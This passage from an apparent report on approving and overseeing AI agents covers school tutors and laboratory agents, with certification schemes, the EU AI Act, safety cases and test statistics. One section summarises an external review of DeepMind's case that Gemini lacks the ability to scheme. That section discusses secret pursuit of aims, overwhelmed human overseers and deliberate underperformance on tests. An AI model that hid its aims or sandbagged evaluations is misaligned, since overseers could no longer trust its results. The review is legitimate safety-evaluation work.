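Suppliers worry about whether the scheme is practical. BESA's *Member Roundtable with the DfE*, which the suppliers' trade association held in September, let companies test whether the scheme was feasible and press for one that is "effective, proportionate, and deliverable". Suppliers have an interest in light rules, but a fixed fee would fall hardest on small firms. With a hypothetical fee of £10,000, a company with 5,000 client schools would pay £2 per school and one with 50 would pay £200. If every change of AI model required a new certificate, a supplier that updates four times a year would have to pay the fee each time or keep an older, possibly worse model. Lower fees for small suppliers and a short retest for small changes would address most of these concerns.

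The delay is a more serious problem. Even if the 18 months began the day the consultation opened, they would end in May 2028. The government wants AI tutoring tools available nationally in 2027, so pupils could be using them for months before any is certified. This is a reason to test the tutoring tools first and leave record systems for later. In the meantime, the government could require the products it buys to meet the existing standards.

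The third objection is that a company may earn a certificate through good paperwork. The best evidence for this comes from the EDDS Institute, which audited ten widely used edtech platforms in the UK between September and December 2025 and described the results to a parliamentary committee. Its auditors read each company's documents, inspected the technology, walked through the product and compared what they saw with the company's claims.

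They found that companies usually offered policies and statements as evidence of compliance, but often couldn't show working controls behind them. In several cases, companies handling children's data couldn't produce a completed data protection assessment, evidence of security testing or a clear account of who was responsible for the data. Governance of AI features was often weak or missing. Some platforms with impressive paperwork lacked safeguards in practice, while others were technically sound but poorly governed. If that is typical, an assessor who only reads documents would approve some platforms that lack safeguards and reject some that are technically sound.

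EDDS kept the companies anonymous and didn't tell the committee how many failed each check, so outsiders can't tell whether "several" means three or eight. Ten platforms can't represent the whole market, and the audits took place before the January 2026 update, so they don't show how well tutors follow the newer rules. EDDS also did not measure learning. It audits edtech companies, according to a paper by its founder, Hillman, so it may benefit if audits become compulsory. But the central finding is plausible, and a school can check it by asking a supplier to demonstrate a control instead of describing it. If a supplier's policy is to delete chats after 30 days, the school can ask to see what remains of a dummy pupil's chat on day 31.

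Such checks are still needed even with good certification. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Filtering accreditation scheme and provider responses* warns that no accredited filter is 100% effective and that schools still have to confirm that theirs works as expected.

### The American teachers' union and its contract terms

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, has used contracts to get binding rules without waiting for a law. It wrote ten principles that school districts can add to their contracts with AI companies. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* that Microsoft adopted the principles in September 2026, about a week after New York and Los Angeles restricted AI in their schools, and that Anthropic has since joined.

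The terms prohibit companies from training AI models on student or educator data, and from offering "companion-style" chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. Companies must report a data breach within 72 hours. If a company breaks the terms, the district can end the contract and seek damages. Microsoft says districts that adopt the terms can legally enforce them, and that about two dozen have expressed interest. That is a very small share of the thousands of American school districts, and those interested have not necessarily signed.

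Unlike England's standards, these terms give a district a remedy if a supplier breaks them. But the district has to discover the breach first. It will probably notice a companion chatbot, but it has little chance of finding out that a company trained a model on its pupils' essays. The EDDS Institute argues that contractual terms can't replace working controls and continuing oversight, and the two work best together. For example, a contract can require the supplier to allow an independent audit.

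Kelly Clancy, a parent of three in Brooklyn who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that doesn't properly address AI's effects on children's well-being and learning. This is too harsh on well-being, since the ban on companion chatbots addresses one of the main risks. But Clancy has a point about learning, because a company could keep every reported promise and still sell a tutor that does pupils' homework for them. Another clause could fix this by requiring the supplier to provide results from an unaided test with comparable pupils and letting the district leave without penalty if its own pupils do worse. Suppliers may resist guaranteeing results that depend partly on teachers, but they have less reason to refuse to measure them.

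Contracts should also cover AI features added to software a school already uses. Google told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A district would be in a much stronger position if its contract guaranteed the existing service without the AI features.

### The EU AI Act

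The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer AI systems in the European Union. It doesn't bind a school in England, but an English supplier that sells its AI tutor in Ireland has to follow it there. The school can reasonably ask that supplier for the documents the Act requires.

The Act classes four uses of AI in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school, college or course
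- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting cheating during tests

An AI tutor probably counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it marks a pupil's work and uses the marks to choose the next month's lessons, but probably not if it only explains fractions on request. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile individuals, and a tutor that keeps a running record of each pupil's weaknesses may well be doing that.

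Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, make the systems record their activity, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They also have to design the systems so that a person can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Schools have to assign competent people to that oversight. Before selling a system for education, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment required by the Act itself, with no outside body involved. National authorities can investigate afterwards. The accuracy requirement is about whether the system judges pupils correctly, and nobody has to show that pupils learn more with it.

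These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. A supplier that calls its tutor "AI Act compliant" in December 2026 is describing preparation for duties that don't yet apply. The date has already moved once, so a school that wants the protections sooner should write them into its contract.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition in education has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a webcam system that judges from pupils' faces whether they are bored. It has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban mostly doesn't conflict with England's requirement to detect distress, because the meaning of a typed message isn't biometric data. But an AI tutor that judged a pupil's mood from their voice would be banned unless an exception applied.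 A supplier selling in both markets should therefore base its distress alerts on what pupils write.

The most important provision for laboratories is the Act's exemption for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent built only to plan yeast experiments would normally be exempt. The exemption doesn't cover a commercial general-purpose assistant that a biologist happens to use for research, though drafting hypotheses with it isn't a high-risk use. The Act also exempts research and testing on a product before it goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid the rules by describing a classroom trial as research. An exempt laboratory agent still has to meet the ordinary rules on chemicals, biological safety and research ethics, but the laboratory can't expect the Act to produce any evidence about the agent.

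### Comparing the instruments

The table shows how each instrument stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who checks | Is learning tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | No, though they overlap with binding laws | The supplier; a school if it chooses | No, but suppliers should back up their claims and publish outcome measures |
| England's proposed certificate | Not yet in operation; voluntary at first, possibly compulsory later | Accredited assessors, in a scheme run by the department | No |
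| EDDS Institute audits | No | EDDS | No |
| AFT contract standards | Yes, once a district and a supplier sign them | The district, which can end the contract or seek damages | None of the reported terms requires it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 | The supplier before sale; national authorities afterwards | No |
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition ban | Yes, since 2 February 2025 | National authorities | No |

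## Assembling the evidence for approval and keeping it current

A certificate or contract can supply some evidence about an agent, but someone in the laboratory or school still has to decide whether the agent may start work. That person needs a method for deciding based on test results and a plan for when those results go out of date.

### From test results to a decision

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) recommends keeping separate records of the test results, what they show about each claim, and the decision. An assessor marks each claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The approver then chooses one of five decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to someone with more authority, remediate (fix the fault and retest) or stop.

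Suppose a school decides that at most 1% of an AI tutor's replies to distressed pupils may be harmful, then runs 100 tests without a failure. The true rate could still be about 3%, so the claim that the tutor meets the limit is unresolved. An approver who had to choose "pass" or "fail" would probably have passed it.

Srivastava's rules don't allow full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. The approver can restrict the agent instead, but the restriction has to stop that harm from reaching anyone. Giving the tutor to only 5% of pupils isn't enough, because those pupils would still face the same danger. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the rules improve decisions, but they do at least guard against treating missing evidence as a sign of safety.

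### Bias, paperwork and old evidence

Leading AI developers have only recently taken up safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Critics have since raised several objections.

One problem with safety cases is confirmation bias, since people who write a case for their own product tend to look for evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That answers Greenblatt only if somebody also looks for evidence against the safety claim, which is a lot to expect from a team that needs the claim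 accepted before it can launch.

A case can also end up being written just to please whoever signs it off. Feakins and colleagues point to aerospace, where engineers trust a system because of the decisions they made throughout its development as well as its final tests. A case written just before release can't have influenced any of those decisions. A buyer can ask the supplier what it changed because of a hazard in the case. If the supplier can't name anything, it probably wrote the case after development.

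Finally, the evidence may describe an older model. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and change that people manage, and AI strains all three assumptions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products run on another company's model, which may change without notice. The LearnLM trial in UK schools ended in June 2025. By the time *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* came out that winter, Google was already advising others to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the model in the trial. Harrison and colleagues call this "intervention drift".

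These are good reasons to have someone else challenge the case, but not to go without a written case. An unwritten judgment would have the same biases and rest on the same old evidence, and nobody could inspect it.

### How a reviewer attacks a case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an attack works. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both exceptional stealth and some awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was unsafe.

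To look for hazards DeepMind might have missed, they worked out for themselves how harm could arise and compared the results with DeepMind's. They concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm even if an agent had no secret aims. They recommend that each reviewer list hazards alone before the group discusses them, so that nobody simply adopts the developer's list or a colleague's.

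DeepMind claimed that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. That claim is a weak point in the argument. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would escape notice, but they do show that a single change can cause severe harm if ordinary checks let it through.

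One untested assumption was that human overseers would cope with the volume of the AI's work. Another was that the model hadn't deliberately done badly on the tests. DeepMind also hadn't specified which tools and memory the "model" included. The reviewers then wrote counter-cases, which are evidence-based arguments that the original case doesn't justify deployment.

The reviewers' verdict was harsh partly because they judged the case as support for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The review took about four person-months, which no school could spare. But one person can do a smaller version in a day by listing what could go wrong before opening the case, asking at each step whether the evidence could be true and the claim still false, and finding out who checked each assumption. Schools that use the same product can share the work. The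 EDDS Institute found that individual schools, trusts and local authorities now assess the same products separately, often without the technical or legal expertise needed.

### What clean tests show

Many claims in a case rest on tests that found no failures. If an agent fails at rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

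| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean conversations; *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 29,956. If 5,000 pupils each have three conversations a week for 38 weeks, they have 570,000 conversations a year. Even at 1 in 10,000, about 57 of those would contain a failure. After only 300 clean tests, the school couldn't rule out a rate that would produce 5,700. Both figures are upper limits on the expected number, and the true number may be much lower.

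Whether 57 failures are acceptable depends on how serious they are. Few parents would mind 57 clumsy hints, but it would be unacceptable for the agent to ignore 57 children's mentions of abuse and continue the math lesson.

Showing that failures are rare can take an impractical number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes how to reduce the number by proving that most cases can't fail and testing only the rest. Suppose hardware makes a fire impossible in every run of a laboratory robot except the 1% that use a hotplate. A failure rate of 1% in those runs is 1 in 10,000 overall, so about 300 hotplate tests without a fire are enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. This is another reason to use physical limits where possible.

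### When the bound doesn't apply

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent tests. Suppose a supplier writes 1,200 scripts and runs 25 variations of each. If results for variations of the same script have a correlation of 0.1, these 30,000 conversations count as only about 8,800 independent tests under Kaur's method, which raises the bound to roughly 1 in 2,900. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate. If a tester sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, they count as one test.

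The tests also have to resemble real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to real users' questions. An agent that handles thirty thousand polite conversations without failing may still fail often with angry or frightened pupils.

The school also has to detect the failures. If it uses an AI grader that catches 72% of them, as in the earlier marking example, it needs about 42,000 conversations without a flagged failure to support the same claim.

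Evaluators should not restart the count after a failure and then report only the latest streak of clean runs. An agent that fails one time in ten will eventually complete 29 clean runs in a row, which would normally support a claim that its failure rate is below 10%. This takes 202 runs on average, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026). The same paper warns that clean results under human review don't show how often the agent would fail without that review.

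The calculation is different for agents that can attempt a task repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a dangerous task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results can support a claim that its chance of finishing the task is below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results can support that claim for only 10 attempts. A research agent that saves its work between attempts is closer to the second case.

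Several of these problems affect the LearnLM trial. The model drafted 3,617 messages, and a later review found no harmful ones and only five with factual errors. Applying 3/*n* gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,200 on the rate of harmful messages. But many messages came from the same conversations, which human tutors were steering, and the later review covered only drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it would have missed a harmful message that a tutor approved unchanged. The trial is good evidence that harmful drafts were uncommon, but it doesn't support a bound as low as 1 in 1,200.

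### Hypothetical case: a chemistry agent

This case and its figures are invented. A university group wants an agent to plan and analyse experiments on how acidity affects the fading of food dyes. The stated use covers water, food dyes, citric acid and sodium citrate, in volumes up to 50 ml and below 40 °C. A chemist approves each plan, a robot carries it out, and the agent interprets the measurements. The group set the limits below before running any tests.

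| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't use other materials or exceed 45 °C | The robot holds only listed bottles, and a separate thermostat cuts the power at 45 °C. A technician tried 30 forbidden actions, and the controls blocked them all | A person could load the wrong bottle |
| Chemists catch at least 80% of errors in its plans | They caught 72 of 80 planted errors, which puts the true rate above about 82% | They knew that a test was under way |
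| At most 5% of its conclusions are wrong | Two chemists repeated 100 experiments and found one wrong conclusion, for an upper bound of 4.7% | Future experiments may be harder |
| At most 5% of its reported numbers lack a traceable source | Someone traced 60 randomly chosen numbers to the raw data without a failure, for an upper bound of 4.9% | A faithful record can contain a bad measurement |

A reviewer looks for flaws in the case and finds that it omits a hazard: a spill could reach the robot's power supply. The group adds a tray and moves the cable. The reviewer also finds a weakness in the evidence for the third claim. The two chemists used the same acidity probe as the agent, so a badly calibrated probe would have given all of them wrong readings. The group repeats 20 of the experiments with another probe and gets the same results. Twenty matching results are still consistent with an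 error rate as high as about 14%, but a faulty probe would have affected most of the measurements, so 20 repeats are enough to reveal it.

The approver allows deployment for six months. A chemist must sign each plan, and a trained person must be in the building during every run. The agent has no internet access. The group must use a different instrument to confirm any result it wants to publish. Approval ends if an unlisted material enters a run, a safety control fails, or the supplier changes the model without notice. It also ends if the chemists find more than two wrong conclusions in any 50 they repeat. Adding bleach, which can release toxic gas when mixed with acid, would require a new case.

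### Hypothetical case: an algebra tutor

The figures in this case are invented too. A group of schools wants a tutor to help 14-year-olds revise algebra they have already studied. Pupils would use it in lessons with a teacher present. The group hopes to eventually offer the tutor to 5,000 pupils.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of conversations contain a wrong explanation or confirm a wrong answer | Teachers read 1,000 conversations and found four failures, for an upper bound of 0.9% | Longer conversations may go worse |
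| The tutor alerts a named adult to at least 99% of messages about danger | All 300 varied test messages produced an alert | Adults wrote the messages, and pupils may use different words |
| Pupils lose no more than 0.2 SD of learning | In a randomised trial with 420 pupils in each group, tutored pupils scored 0.05 SD higher on an unaided test three weeks later (plausible range −0.09 to +0.19) | Nobody knows the effect after a year |
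| Teachers notice at least half of the tutor's mistakes during lessons | They noticed nine of 40 mistakes planted in dummy pupils' chats | None that could rescue the claim |

The fourth claim has failed, so the approver can't deploy the tutor without restrictions. The case relied on teachers to catch the tutor's mistakes, but they were too busy with 30 pupils. A wrong algebra explanation seldom does serious or irreversible harm, though, so restricted use is reasonable if something else catches the mistakes. The approver allows 300 pupils to use the tutor for one term. At the end of each lesson, pupils check their answers against a printed key, and teachers go over any disagreement with the whole class. The schools then repeat the planted-error test with the new routine.

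A reviewer would question the second claim most closely. If 200 pupils a year mention danger to the tutor, a 1% miss rate means two children get no help. The reviewer would ask for another 300 messages, written by youth workers in pupils' slang, and for a permanent button that calls an adult without relying on the tutor's judgment.

The other conditions are that the tutor can't open pupil records or submit work, and that it switches off outside lessons. Approval ends if the tutor misses a real message about danger, if spot checks show wrong explanations in more than 1% of conversations, or if a later unaided test shows a loss greater than 0.2 SD. None of this evidence covers homework or pupils learning algebra for the first time.

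### Releasing an agent in stages

In a first stage, the chemistry agent can plan experiments without anyone acting on its plans. The chemists follow their own plans, and the group compares the two. At every later stage with human review, the software should save the agent's draft before anyone corrects it. The drafts are better evidence than the corrected versions of how the agent would do alone, though people may still be guiding the work around them.

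The algebra tutor could expand from 300 pupils to 1,500 and then 5,000. The 300 pupils would have about 10,800 conversations in a 12-week term. At two minutes per conversation, teachers would need 360 hours to read them all, so an AI grader can read everything while teachers read a sample. Before each stage, the approver writes down which results would allow the next one and which would send the tutor back. Removing supervision always requires new evidence, even if the number of pupils stays the same.

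Testing in stages doesn't help if the outcome is already decided. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises Ben Williamson's criticism that England's programme goes from prototype to pilot to national standard, although AI in schools is contested and deserves wider democratic debate. The government's promise to drop the idea if it doesn't work would be more credible if it published which results would make it stop.

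### Incidents and spot checks

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes "dynamic" safety cases, in which data collected while the system is in use raise or lower confidence in a claim. A school can do this without special software by choosing a number to monitor for each claim and the level that triggers a review.

Spot checks work well for common failures. If 1% of conversations contain a failure, a teacher who reads 100 at random each week will see at least one failure in 63% of weeks. But if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a year of checks would cover 3,800 of the 570,000 conversations and probably include none of the 57 failures. For rare failures, the school has to rely on alerts and incident reports.

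Students rarely report a tutor's mistakes, so staff should report any they find in chats or homework. Reports should include near misses, such as an alert that went to the wrong adult, who happened to pass it on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that industries with dangerous systems encourage people to report such failures early and learn from them. Each report needs the time, the model version, what happened, and who will respond by when. People will report less if they expect blame, and a term with no reports may only mean that nobody is checking for mistakes.

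### What to retest after a change

Srivastava suggests listing the parts of the system that each piece of evidence depends on. After a change, the assessor repeats only the tests that depend on the changed part. If nobody has recorded what a result depends on, any change beyond a minor patch should trigger a retest.

| Change | Chemistry agent | Algebra tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Planted errors in plans; repeated experiments | All conversation tests; a new learning trial if the model is very different |
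| Prompt | Planted errors in plans; a set of past experiments with known answers | Requests for the answer; messages about danger; a sample of ordinary lessons |
| Tools or permissions | Forbidden actions, including sequences of steps that are safe separately | Attempts to open records or submit work |
| Users | Planted errors with the new reviewers | Conversations typical of the new pupils; an unaided test; a new case if they are younger or work alone |

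A new model doesn't affect the evidence about the thermostat, because the thermostat works without the model. Not every update requires a new learning trial, either. Harrison and colleagues distinguish the technology, which changes quickly, from its teaching features and aims, which may last longer. If the tutor still gives hints in the same way after a small update, a school could reasonably keep relying on the earlier trial and repeat a small trial each year.

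Small changes can also add up. Srivastava recommends a limit on them but doesn't propose a number. A school might, for example, treat every fifth minor update as a major one. To detect unannounced changes by the supplier, the school can ask the same 50 questions each week and compare the answers. The approval should expire no later than the evidence it depends on.

### Who can stop the agent

Stopping an agent should be easier than starting it. Any technician or teacher who sees a danger should be able to pause the agent at once, without asking permission. A needless pause wastes a lesson or a day's experiments, but that loss is small compared with the harm that pausing might prevent. People will hesitate less if they have a fallback, such as printed exercises for the class.

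Restarting the agent should require evidence and a decision by a named person who doesn't benefit from its use. For systems that could cause severe harm, Srivastava's rules require an approver who is neither an evaluator nor the business owner. In the chemistry case, the department's safety officer should decide, since the group leader may be under pressure to finish a paper. In the schools, a senior leader who didn't choose the product should decide, and the safeguarding lead should be able to veto a restart after any incident involving a child's safety.

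The supplier should be able to stop its product but not restart it in a school. The EDDS Institute found that schools are responsible for edtech without the authority or evidence they need, so the contract must give the school its own switch and access to the logs. The person with the power to stop the agent also needs a deputy, because an agent that runs through weekends and holidays may fail while that person is away.
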